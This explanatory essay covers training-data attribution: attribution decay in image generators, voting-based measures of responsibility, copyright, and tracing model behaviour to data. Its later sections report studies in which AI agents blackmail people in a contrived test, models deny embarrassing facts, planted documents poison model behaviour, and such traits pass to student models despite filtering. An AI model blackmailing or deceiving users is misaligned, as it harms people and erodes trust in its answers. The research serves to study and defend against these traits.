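
Switching off components might produce the decay even if ordinary retraining would not. The researchers therefore trained 1,282 separate models on small sets of digits, removing images by retraining without them, and found the decay there too. The decay also appeared in models that respond to text prompts, and with each of four measures of the difference between images.

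One image is also a smaller share of a larger training set. This affects the Campin comparison, where the average artist supplied one of every 744 works to the first ensemble and one of every 2,108 to the second. The decay persisted when the researchers kept the removed share constant.

How surprising that is depends on what the removed images have in common. Suppose birthweights have a standard deviation of 500 grams. Removing one random baby from 100 typically moves the mean by about 5 grams. Removing 100 random babies from 10,000, also 1%, typically moves it by only half a gram, because the heavy and light babies largely cancel out. Removing the lightest 1% would move the mean by about 13 grams in either sample. So we should expect the effect of removing a mixed group to shrink as the dataset grows, even if the group's share stays constant, but the effect of removing a group of similar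 examples may not shrink at all.

The experiments have several other limits:

- They used ensembles, which few commercial generators resemble. The ensembles' pictures were about as good as those of 24 ordinary diffusion models with the same training data, but good pictures don't guarantee the same dependence on individual images. The 1,282 ordinary models help here only for small sets of digits.
- They tested images. MIT describes it as an open question whether large language models, the subject of the best-known copyright suits, behave in the same way.
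- They did not remove arbitrary combinations of sources. The design makes this difficult, because each removal switches off about half of the remaining components. With 22 components, removing five unrelated artists would often leave none. In the small example above, removing just A and F switches off everything.

In the preprint, the paintings and celebrity images may also have influenced the outputs through a separate network, an autoencoder, which turned the components' compressed images into full pictures. Most of the ensembles trained on these images used the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, and Dai and Gifford acknowledge that its vast training data may include some of the same images. Switching off components would not remove anything the autoencoder had learned from those images. To avoid this, they trained a separate autoencoder for some of the celebrity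 ensembles, but not for the paintings. Gifford calls the method "absolute", which is too strong for the paintings, though the autoencoder's earlier training is unlikely to explain the decay.

### From no effect to no responsibility

Dai draws a conclusion about responsibility from these results. His argument, as MIT reports it, runs roughly as follows:

1. If removing an item would not change an output, that item is not responsible for the output.
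2. For some outputs, no single removal would change anything.
3. Therefore no item is responsible for those outputs.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the experiments support the claim about removals, at least approximately. But no experiment can establish that an item is responsible only if removing it would make a difference, because that is a philosophical claim.

Nearly all the pictures did change slightly, and slight effects can add up. Each baby in a sample of 10,000 has a tiny effect on the mean, but together the babies determine it completely. A tiny effect is therefore a reason to assign a tiny share of responsibility rather than none.

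The claim faces a harder test when the effect really is zero. Suppose 11 people vote, six votes are enough to win, and Mr B beats Mr G by 11–0. If any one voter had chosen Mr G, Mr B would still have won. By the leave-one-out test, none of the voters is responsible for his victory, although he won only because they voted for him. This is *overdetermination*, in which an outcome has several sufficient causes. Here, any six of the votes would have been enough.

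Overdetermination is different from not knowing who is responsible. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes ten marksmen who fire at a prisoner and kill him. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman is fully responsible for the death, and anyone who inspected the rifles could identify him. But inspecting the ballots after an 11–0 vote would not identify a decisive voter, because there isn't one, and better measurements could not find a decisive training image for an overdetermined generated picture for the same reason.

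The leave-one-out test applies the old idea that a cause makes a difference from what would have happened without it. David Lewis held this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), but he did not think every cause had to pass the simple test. Suppose two assassins aim at a dictator, and the second holds his fire only because he sees the first one shoot. The dictator would have died without the first assassin, yet her shot killed him. Lewis counted her shot as a cause because a chain of events led from the trigger to the bullet to the death, with each event depending on the one before.

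### Three ways to divide an election

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, use the 11–0 vote to introduce a different measure. They ask how many other votes would have to change before this voter's choice became decisive. If that number is k,

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

In the 11–0 vote, five voters would have to switch to Mr G, making the result 6–5, before any one of the remaining six could change the winner. Each voter's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/6. If the result had been 6–5, no one else would have to switch, and each of the six voters in the majority would have a degree of 1.

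These degrees are not shares, because the 11 voters' degrees add up to almost two. The *Shapley value*, from game theory, does divide up the whole result. Imagine that the 11 supporters arrive in random order, and give all the credit to the one whose vote completes the majority. That person is always the sixth to arrive. Each voter comes sixth in one out of every 11 possible orders, so each gets a share of 1/11. In general, participant i receives

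φᵢ = the average of v(S with i) − v(S) over all orders

where S is the set of participants who arrive before i, and v is what a set achieves by itself, here 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

The last column of the table below shows a case that is closer to a training set. In this case, 50 documents state the same fact, and any one of them would have been enough for a model to learn it.

| | Each voter, 11–0 | Each winning voter, 6–5 | Each voter, 1,001–0 | Each of 50 documents |
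|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/11 | 1/6 | 1/1,001 | 1/50 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/6 | 1 | 1/501 | 1/50 |

The Shapley value is the natural way to divide money, because the shares add up to the total. The degree of responsibility measures how close a participant came to being decisive, and Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They concede that this measure can be too coarse. The only voter in a 1–0 election and a winning voter in a 100–99 election both have a degree of 1, although their Shapley values are 1 and 1/100.

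Either measure avoids the odd result that a unanimous election has no responsible voters. Courts have a similar reason to hold people responsible when no one person's act made a difference. If two people throw rocks at a $100 bottle and both rocks hit at once, neither throw made a difference, but the owner would recover nothing if a court held neither person liable. Chockler and Halpern explain that American law does not halve each person's responsibility, so if one of them has no money, the owner can recover the full $100 from the other.

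### What the leave-one-out test gets right

Lewis thought overdetermination was an unfair test of a theory of causes, because people have no clear judgements about it. His view has some merit, since most people would agree that the voters elected Mr B but might hesitate to say that the seventh voter did.

A stronger defence of the leave-one-out test is that people have good reason to want its result. A painter may want to know whether a company needed her work to produce a certain picture. If the company could have made the same picture without it, that matters to her bargaining position, whether or not her work counts as a cause. The other measures don't change that fact, and in a large training set they would also give her little credit. If one of a million interchangeable images were hers, its Shapley value would be a millionth of the total.

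The comparison with voting also makes the alternatives look easier to apply than they are. A ballot records which side it supports, so we know who deserves a share of Mr B's victory, but training images carry no such record. To calculate Shapley values exactly, we would need to know what the model would produce from every combination of sources, and 744 artists have about 10²²⁴ combinations. Researchers can estimate the values from a sample of these, but each combination requires a new model or a good approximation of one.

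A test can also count too many things as causes. Halpern compares his approach with the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. This works well for the election, since any six votes are sufficient and each of the six is necessary to that set. But almost any training image might be necessary to some set of images barely large enough to teach a model to draw. The test could therefore count nearly every training image as a cause of every picture, which would be useless for deciding whom to credit.

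The experiments support the conclusion that no single source was necessary for certain pictures. The further conclusion that no source was responsible assumes that only a necessary source can be responsible, which is false for elections. Dai and Gifford's explanation of the decay makes this a serious problem. According to Melcher, they conjecture that a large training set contains the same features many times over, so when one source is removed, plenty of others still supply them. This is overdetermination, and the leave-one-out test misses causes in such cases. Dai and Gifford also expect that removing duplicates from a training set might make its outputs easier to attribute.

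The false attribution rate depends on the same principle. If a model learned to draw a certain kind of cloud from 50 paintings, the closest match to its output may well be one of them. The leave-one-out test would count that match as false, just as it would reject every name on the list of Mr B's voters.

We could test for redundancy by removing larger and larger groups of similar images until the picture changed. *GUDA* (2026) estimates the effect of removing a whole group, such as an artistic style. It briefly retrains a diffusion model to behave as if the group had not been in its training data, then measures how much worse the model fits the picture. In experiments with styles and types of object, this identified the most influential group more reliably than visual similarity or methods that trace the influence of single images. A picture can therefore depend heavily on a style even if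 it doesn't depend on any one painter.

### Copyright and the question of access

In American copyright law, someone who cannot prove copying directly can usually argue that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. The preprint suggests that unattributable pictures may avoid this standard, because the model did not need access to any particular work to make them. Melcher says the journal study makes the same point and describes how to exploit it by generating many pictures, measuring each one's radius, and keeping those below the threshold.

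A company that trained its generator on a painting had access to the painting, even if another generator could have made the same picture without it. Copyright law protects people who produce a similar work independently. That defence might apply to a version of the generator that doesn't use the painter's work, but the company didn't sell that version.

Gifford takes the results as evidence that these models are creative. He told MIT that outputs with no link to any single training example raise questions about fair use, about whether anyone can copyright them, and about how to pay authors. He thinks companies that deny making derivative works should redesign their models so that they can prove it. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, is more cautious. He said in the same article that courts could use working attribution to determine whether a similarity came from copying or coincidence.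 Since the study suggests that attribution will fail for the interesting models, he expects courts to need other ways to assess copying.

Melcher is much more critical. He objects that removing a file does not remove the work, because a famous painting survives in reproductions, crops and descriptions throughout any large collection. If a model produces a recognisable copy of the painting, the information must have come from the training data, whichever file supplied it. Dai partly agrees. When Yavuz (2026) asked him about David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash* for *'Attribution decay' complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, Dai replied that a model trained without Hockney's works might still produce something like it if traces of the painting remained elsewhere in the data. This would show that the model did not need Hockney's own files, but the picture could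 still depend on his work through those traces.

A legal defence based on decay would also reward companies for taking more material. Dai called it ironic that "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is". Asked whether his findings excused technology companies, he said it was trickier than that, because if every artist joined a lawsuit, removing all their work would leave no model. The result of the test therefore depends on who sues. A thousand painters might win together but could each lose if they sued separately, because the work of the other 999 would still be in the training set.

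The effect of removing a claimant's work from the training set could also depend on how much of the relevant material the claimant owns. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) mentions the suit by Disney and other studios against the image generator Midjourney. A studio may own most of the images of one of its characters, and removing them all would probably have far more effect than removing one painter's landscapes, although pictures by fans would remain.

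To show that a company trained a model on her paintings without permission, an artist needs evidence about the training set, not about where any output came from. Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* is therefore wrong to say in its headline that the study found such proof impossible. As Yavuz notes, a company could show that a particular picture was unattributable and still be liable for the training itself. The study also did not find that every output is unattributable, since commercial generators still occasionally produce near-copies of training images.

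Some arguments against AI companies do not require tracing an output to particular training examples. Melcher recommends that artists argue AI pictures have flooded the market and driven down prices. American judges disagree about this argument. In June 2025, Judge Alsup rejected it in a case against Anthropic, comparing AI training to teaching schoolchildren to write. Two days later, in a case against Meta, Judge Chhabria called that comparison inapt and wrote that harm to the market would often decide such cases. He still ruled for Meta, because the writers who sued had not argued the point or collected evidence for it.

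### Paying and crediting artists

The choice of measure affects royalties. Suppose a company earns $100 from pictures in a certain style, and the work of either of two painters would have been enough to teach it. If the company pays each painter the leave-one-out effect of her work, it pays them nothing. If it uses the Shapley value, each painter gets $50. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) proposes that copyright owners allow training in return for shares of the revenue based on their Shapley values. This is fairer to people whose work is similar, but it requires an estimate of what the model would be worth if it were trained on different combinations of owners' work.

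A tool can credit training examples without proving that they caused an output. *AI-tribution* (Barnett, Pruyne and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows people making music with AI which training songs are most similar to the result. The 26 musicians, media makers and listeners who tried it were overwhelmingly positive. Such a list can help a musician discover related work or notice an accidental copy. But Dai and Gifford's results are a good reason not to present the most similar song as the one that produced the output, and similarity would be a poor basis for payment.

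Geddes (2026), in an American law journal, wants Congress to strengthen artists' rights to attribution instead of making infringement easier to prove, partly because imitations of an artist's style make it hard for customers to find her authentic work. Clear labels could help with that even if nobody knew which images had influenced the imitation. In *Attribution in the Age of AI*, written for the licensing organisation Creative Commons, Hardinges and Bejan (2026) are optimistic that AI systems can credit their sources.

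Melcher concludes that any record of whose work a company used has to be made before training, because nobody can recover this from the finished model. That goes too far, since removing whole groups of training images can still reveal which styles a picture depends on. But he is right that keeping a list of the training images and their owners would be much easier. The company could then pay artists for the use of their work in training without deciding which of them was responsible for each picture.

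## What can still be attributed in very large training sets

Dai and Gifford's image generators didn't need any one painter's work, probably because other painters supplied the same features. But some outputs depend on records that have no such substitutes. In a sample of 10,000 newborns, removing a baby who weighs 1,350 grams changes the mean by 0.155 grams. Now suppose a model predicts birthweight from the average at each baby's own hospital, and this baby's hospital has only five records. If the other four babies average 2,900 grams, removing her raises the hospital's prediction by 310 grams, from 2,590 to 2,900, however many records the other hospitals supply.

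The influence function shows why, despite its factor of 1/n. Suppose only m of the n training examples bear on an output, through a parameter that affects nothing else. If each of them adds a curvature of h to its own loss, the average loss curves by mh/n along that parameter. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian means dividing by this curvature, so the effect of removing one of the m examples is about

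(1/n) × g / (mh/n) = g / (mh)

where g is the product of the two gradients. The size of the training set cancels out. Attribution decay occurs when m grows along with n, as it does for pictures of clouds, but not when a collection gains a billion documents about other things.

A rare example can also lose its effect because the model never learns it. Developers often add a penalty that keeps parameters small. If the penalty adds a fixed curvature λ, the effect becomes g / (mh + nλ), which shrinks once nλ is larger than mh. But then the model no longer reproduces the rare fact, so there is no output to trace.

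### Texts and facts with few sources

A long passage repeated word for word is the easiest output to trace. Suppose a good guesser has a 1 in 20 chance of getting each next word right. The chance of getting 50 words in a row is then about 1 in 10⁶⁵, so a match of that length is almost conclusive evidence that the model learned the passage, unless the passage is predictable, such as a list of numbers. The chance of getting five words in a row is about 1 in 3 million, and a large collection will contain many matches of that length by accident.

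The match identifies a text, which may appear in many files. If 500 web pages quote the same poem, removing one page probably changes nothing, but removing all 500 might leave the model unable to recite it. For most purposes, we should therefore treat the copies as one data source.

Facts are harder to attribute because a model can state them in its own words. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier study how to find the document that best supports an answer. Their benchmark contains 3,537 invented Wikipedia-style articles, along with decoys that cover the same topics but leave out the answers, so a method that only recognises topics should do badly.

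The document that best supports an answer may not be the one that most influenced it. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) notes that influential examples often don't state the fact in question. If a model correctly says that an obscure painter was born in Lyon, pages about other French painters may have done more to make "Lyon" likely than the one page that gives his birthplace. We could test this by retraining the model without that page. If it still said Lyon, it would have been guessing from a general pattern.

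A small set of documents can affect a model's behaviour as well as its knowledge. Souly and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic and partner institutions in the UK, found that a small, roughly constant number of planted documents could change a model's behaviour however large the training set was. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this result with a more diffuse trait that depended on what share of the data was planted. In a case like the one Souly and colleagues studied, m stays the same as n grows. Removing one of the documents may do little, but removing the whole set should matter as much in a huge collection as in a small one.

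### Removing a whole source

Most abilities depend on far more documents, so it makes sense to study the effects of groups of documents. A group's effect is also much easier to measure. Suppose removing one document lowers the probability of an answer by 0.01 percentage points, and that probability varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. We would need two million runs with the document and two million without it to get a standard error half the size of the effect. If we remove 1,000 similar documents and their effects add up, the probability falls by 10 points, and we need only two runs with the documents and two without them for the same relative precision.

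Even four runs are too expensive for the largest models. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested in *Small-to-Large Generalization* whether small models can stand in for larger ones. They trained language models of several sizes on each of ten training sets, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four chosen by data-selection methods. They then measured the models' losses on six test sets.

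Changing the training set generally had similar effects on models with 57 million and 760 million parameters, although the small models used 175 times less compute. On some multiple-choice tests, the small models' losses tracked those of the large models even though the small models' answers were no better than guesses. This is possible because raising the probability of the right answer from 10% to 20% lowers the loss, but doesn't change accuracy if the model still prefers a wrong answer.

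The losses agreed less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering tests, especially for the smallest models. On TriviaQA, this may be because a small model can store few rare facts, so it gains less from a source that contains many of them. The study also had only ten training sets, and a correlation of 0.9 measured on ten points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.98. Because the sets were so different, the results are more useful for choosing between Wikipedia and another large source than for deciding whether to remove a single website.

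To study individual training examples, Khaddaj and colleagues calculated TRAK scores with image classifiers of different sizes and tested all the scores on the largest classifier. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the linear datamodelling score was at best about 0.21, and it fell only to 0.19 with classifiers 1,000 times smaller. Small classifiers were therefore almost as good as the largest one for this purpose, but none was very good. Khaddaj and colleagues attribute the low linear datamodelling scores to current estimation methods and randomness in training, so these scores do not show that the examples had no effect.

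### A map of 576 groups

Before removing a source, a developer has to decide which one to test. *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the group behind the position paper on pretraining, mapped a model's training data for this purpose. The researchers used OLMo 3, a language model with 7 billion parameters whose training data is public. Automatic classifiers sorted the documents into 24 topics, such as literature, and 24 formats, such as question-and-answer forums. The researchers then sampled up to 10,000 documents from each of the 576 combinations, 5.68 million in all.

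Each document's influence score came from comparing its gradient with the gradients of test questions, and the scores were then averaged within each group. Averaging 10,000 scores reduces independent errors by a factor of 100, but it doesn't reduce errors that the whole group shares.

Three of the four tests, on science reasoning, science knowledge and social-science knowledge, had similar maps, with high scores for technical documentation. The fourth, SocialIQA, asks about everyday social situations. Its scores correlated at 0.22 or less with those of any other test, while the other three correlated with each other at 0.53 or more. Literature and social life had positive average scores for SocialIQA but negative ones for the other three.

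One group had a surprisingly large effect on this comparison. Documents that the classifiers labelled as both "literature" and "customer support" scored 16 standard deviations above the average for SocialIQA. The squares of the 576 standardised scores add up to 576, so this group alone accounts for 16²/576, or 44%, of their variance. It also scored well below average on the two knowledge tests, which alone lowers SocialIQA's correlation with one of them by about 0.2 and with the other by 0.16. Matlin and colleagues conclude that the difference does not come from one group, and the averages for whole topics and formats support them, but the correlation exaggerates how much SocialIQA differs from the knowledge tests across the other 575 groups.

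They checked the scores with *unlearning*, further training that makes a finished model forget chosen documents. For each topic, they compared forgetting the most influential documents with forgetting random ones.

| Test | Did forgetting the influential documents do more damage? |
|---|---|
| SocialIQA (social reasoning) | Yes, clearly |
| MMLU STEM (science knowledge) | Weak evidence that it did |
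| MMLU Social Sciences | No significant difference |
| ARC-Challenge (science reasoning) | No, typically slightly less |

Both sets of documents came from the same topic, so this checks the ranking of documents within topics more than the map itself. To show that social reasoning depends on literature, we would need to compare literature with other topics. Unlearning is also an imperfect substitute for retraining, because a model may recover a behaviour it seemed to have forgotten, or may also lose related knowledge.

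Attribution can also use units that are too large. The position paper describes work by Coalson and colleagues (2025) on toxic language in a small model. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxicity reduced it by no more than 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by a third but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. The researchers then scored single tokens and trained the model with a penalty on about 2% of them, which reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. Most of the text in the documents that contributed to toxicity had been harmless or useful.

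### Traits that survive deletion

Developers often train a *student* model on answers written by a *teacher* model, a method called distillation. The student can pick up traits that, unlike toxic words, nobody can see in the answers. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* gives the example of a teacher that likes owls, whose student comes to like owls too after training only on lists of numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* traces this effect, in two models, to a single vector that the student learns to add to its internal activity. If so, each list may push the student slightly in the same direction, and thousands of these pushes could add up even though no single list matters much.

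This usually requires the teacher and student to have the same base model. Conmy (2026), in *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, therefore chose students from different families, and some traits still passed to them through answers to 20,000 ordinary prompts. Google's Gemma 3, for example, tends to express distress when repeatedly told it is wrong. Conmy removed every answer in which an AI judge found even slight negative emotion, but a student trained on the rest still showed more distress than a student taught by a different model. The inherited distress was mild, and stricter filtering, which removed 1,988 answers instead of 1,011, lowered the student's average score only from 0.68 to 0.63 out of 10.

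Conmy also used a contrived test in which an AI agent has the opportunity to blackmail someone. The teacher, Gemma 4, did so nearly every time. The student, an Nvidia model, had done so in 4.7% of runs before training on Gemma's answers. Conmy suspected the 844 prompts that involved role-play and tried two ways of dealing with them:

| Training data | Blackmail rate after training |
|---|---|
| All of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
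| Role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Role-play prompts kept, but answered by another model | 8.7% |

Removing the role-play answers in a leave-one-group-out test had no effect on the blackmail rate, but replacing them with different answers to the same prompts reduced it by two thirds. A plausible explanation is that a student with no examples of role-play generalises from the teacher's other answers, which carry the same tendencies. The replacement answers teach it to behave differently. The result of deleting examples may therefore not predict the result of replacing them, or vice versa.

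A third trait followed the same pattern. A small Llama model learned from a Qwen model that often denies facts embarrassing to the Chinese government. The share of such facts that the Llama model actively denied rose from 1% to about 35%, even though Conmy had removed the only four answers on sensitive Chinese topics among the 20,000. Adding 660 prompts on those topics, with answers from an honest model, lowered the rate to about 5%.

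Transfer does not always happen. When Conmy used a Qwen base model as the student in the blackmail experiment, the rate stayed at 0–1%. But filtering has failed outside his setup too. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found the same contrast in Google's Gemini, where changing the teacher for a small set of prompts removed blackmail and confusion about the date, but dropping the prompts did not. They still do not know which data points are responsible. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, report that filtering had little effect on most of the broad habits they examined in OLMo, such as using bold type or telling users that their feelings are valid.

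Sometimes the training data may contain no visible examples of a behaviour to remove. *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (Koghuashvili, 2026) reports that a student model can learn to rationalise breaking a rule even from training data in which no answer could break one. The effect of an example also depends on the rest of the data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that the same examples had little effect in one training set and a large effect in another.

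Researchers could still attribute the trait to a teacher model in Conmy's experiments, and in the cases of blackmail and date confusion in Gemini. A teacher's answers have a common origin, so they can be treated as one data source, and we can test that source's influence by having another model answer the same prompts. This works even if nobody can tell which answers carried the trait.

### Finding the answers that carry a trait

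In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried to identify such answers in data where they already knew the trait. The answers came from teachers that favoured Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the United Kingdom, and had been filtered for overt references. Their method, GradDiff, identifies the trait without needing a description of it. According to Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a satirical summary written by an AI model, GradDiff returned US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling.

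The same summary gives results for replacing just 1% of the affected answers, or about 40 out of 4,000, with clean ones:

| How the researchers chose the 1% | How often the student mentioned the favoured subject |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 63% |
| At random | 61% |
| By an AI judge | 54% |
| By MAGIC, an attribution method | 37% |
| By SwapMagic, the researchers' new method | 31% |

The choice of answers would not have mattered if each had carried an equal share of the trait, so the trait was apparently less evenly spread than it looked. The clean answers may also have pushed the student away from the trait. Either way, attribution worked much better than reading the answers to look for the trait.

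The conditions were unusually favourable because every affected answer had a counterpart written by the same model without the preference, which developers of a real model would rarely have. According to the summary, the methods were also slow and expensive, and Rosser and colleagues themselves consider the task unrealistically favourable. For now, this is evidence that a diffuse trait can be traced to particular training examples, but not that anyone can find such examples in a leading model's training data.

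### Models designed for tracing

Developers can try to build a model that is easier to trace, instead of tracing a finished one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs. Its developers labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts and built the model to use those concepts in its predictions.

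A language model gives each possible next token a score, and a higher score makes the token more likely. In Steerling, the score is a sum:

score of a token = Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · w) + r · w

Here aᵢ is how active concept i is, vᵢ is the direction that represents it inside the model, w is a set of weights for the token, and r is whatever the concepts do not cover. If a medical concept contributes 2 to a score of 3, that contribution is part of the model's actual calculation rather than an estimate made afterwards. The design reduces performance modestly, with the model's average benchmark performance within about 10% of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

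The exact sum links an output to concepts, but it does not link those concepts to the documents the model learned them from. To trace an output to training data, the system retrieves similar passages, which can reveal a near-copy or show a developer what the model might have learned from. But similarity can be a poor guide to influence, as the tests on GPT-2 Small showed. Steerling's representations may be a better guide because they are organised around concepts, but testing this would require retraining the model without the retrieved passages. Dai and Gifford designed their ensembles to avoid such retraining.

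Correcting a model may not require knowing which documents were responsible. Madsen and colleagues can strengthen or weaken a concept's influence directly, without retraining the model. That would not help an author find out whether the model depended on her book.

### Attribution as a guide to choosing data

In their November 2026 position paper, Matlin and colleagues argue that attribution should be judged by whether it improves decisions about *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text. A list of the most influential documents is not enough to guide these decisions, because the kind of text that helped a model earlier may not help it next. For example, simple arithmetic exercises may have taught a model to add, but more of them will help little once it can.

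Matlin and colleagues want researchers to use attribution to find a general property of useful documents, then test it on a new collection against ways of selecting data that need less compute. Every method should have the same total compute, including any used for attribution. This standard is demanding because the 576-group study used about 37,000 GPU-hours, and a competing method could use as much for extra training. They report no experiments of their own, but they say they would be refuted if selection rules derived from attribution failed to beat the methods that need less compute.

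Some evidence suggests that attribution can help. *Concept Influence*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which training on the "safest" 5% of a data set produced a model that was as capable as one trained on all of it, with much less harmful behaviour. The most successful method was a simple approximation of full attribution that needs less compute, which fits the argument for taking compute into account.

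The proposed standard suits developers better than other people who want attribution. An artist asking for payment, or an investigator tracing a leaked address, wants to know where an existing output came from. A method could answer that correctly and still be useless for choosing the next training set. A selection rule might also improve a model even if the explanation behind it was wrong, much as Efron's forests predicted cancer accurately without identifying the genes that mattered. Matlin and colleagues accept this and ask for different evidence for each kind of claim. We can likewise ask for different evidence for different behaviours, ordered here from those with the most concentrated sources to those with the most widely spread.

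| Behaviour | Source | What we can claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a long passage word for word | One text, perhaps in many copies | The model learned this text | An exact match too long to be chance, and a search for other copies |
| Stating a rare fact | One or a few documents | The model knows the fact because of these documents | Retraining without all of them makes the model get it wrong |
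| Behaving in a way that a small, fixed number of documents taught | Those documents together | The set was necessary, though perhaps no single document was | The behaviour disappears after retraining without the whole set |
| Doing well in one subject | A website, topic or other large group | The group improves performance | Retraining with the group replaced by the same amount of other data, using smaller models if necessary |
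| Showing a trait inherited from a teacher model | Many of the teacher's answers, often with no visible sign of the trait | The trait came from this teacher | The trait weakens when another model answers the same prompts |
| Producing something that many sources could have taught | Interchangeable examples throughout the data | No single source was necessary | Removing each source in turn changes almost nothing; removing larger groups shows what the output does depend on |
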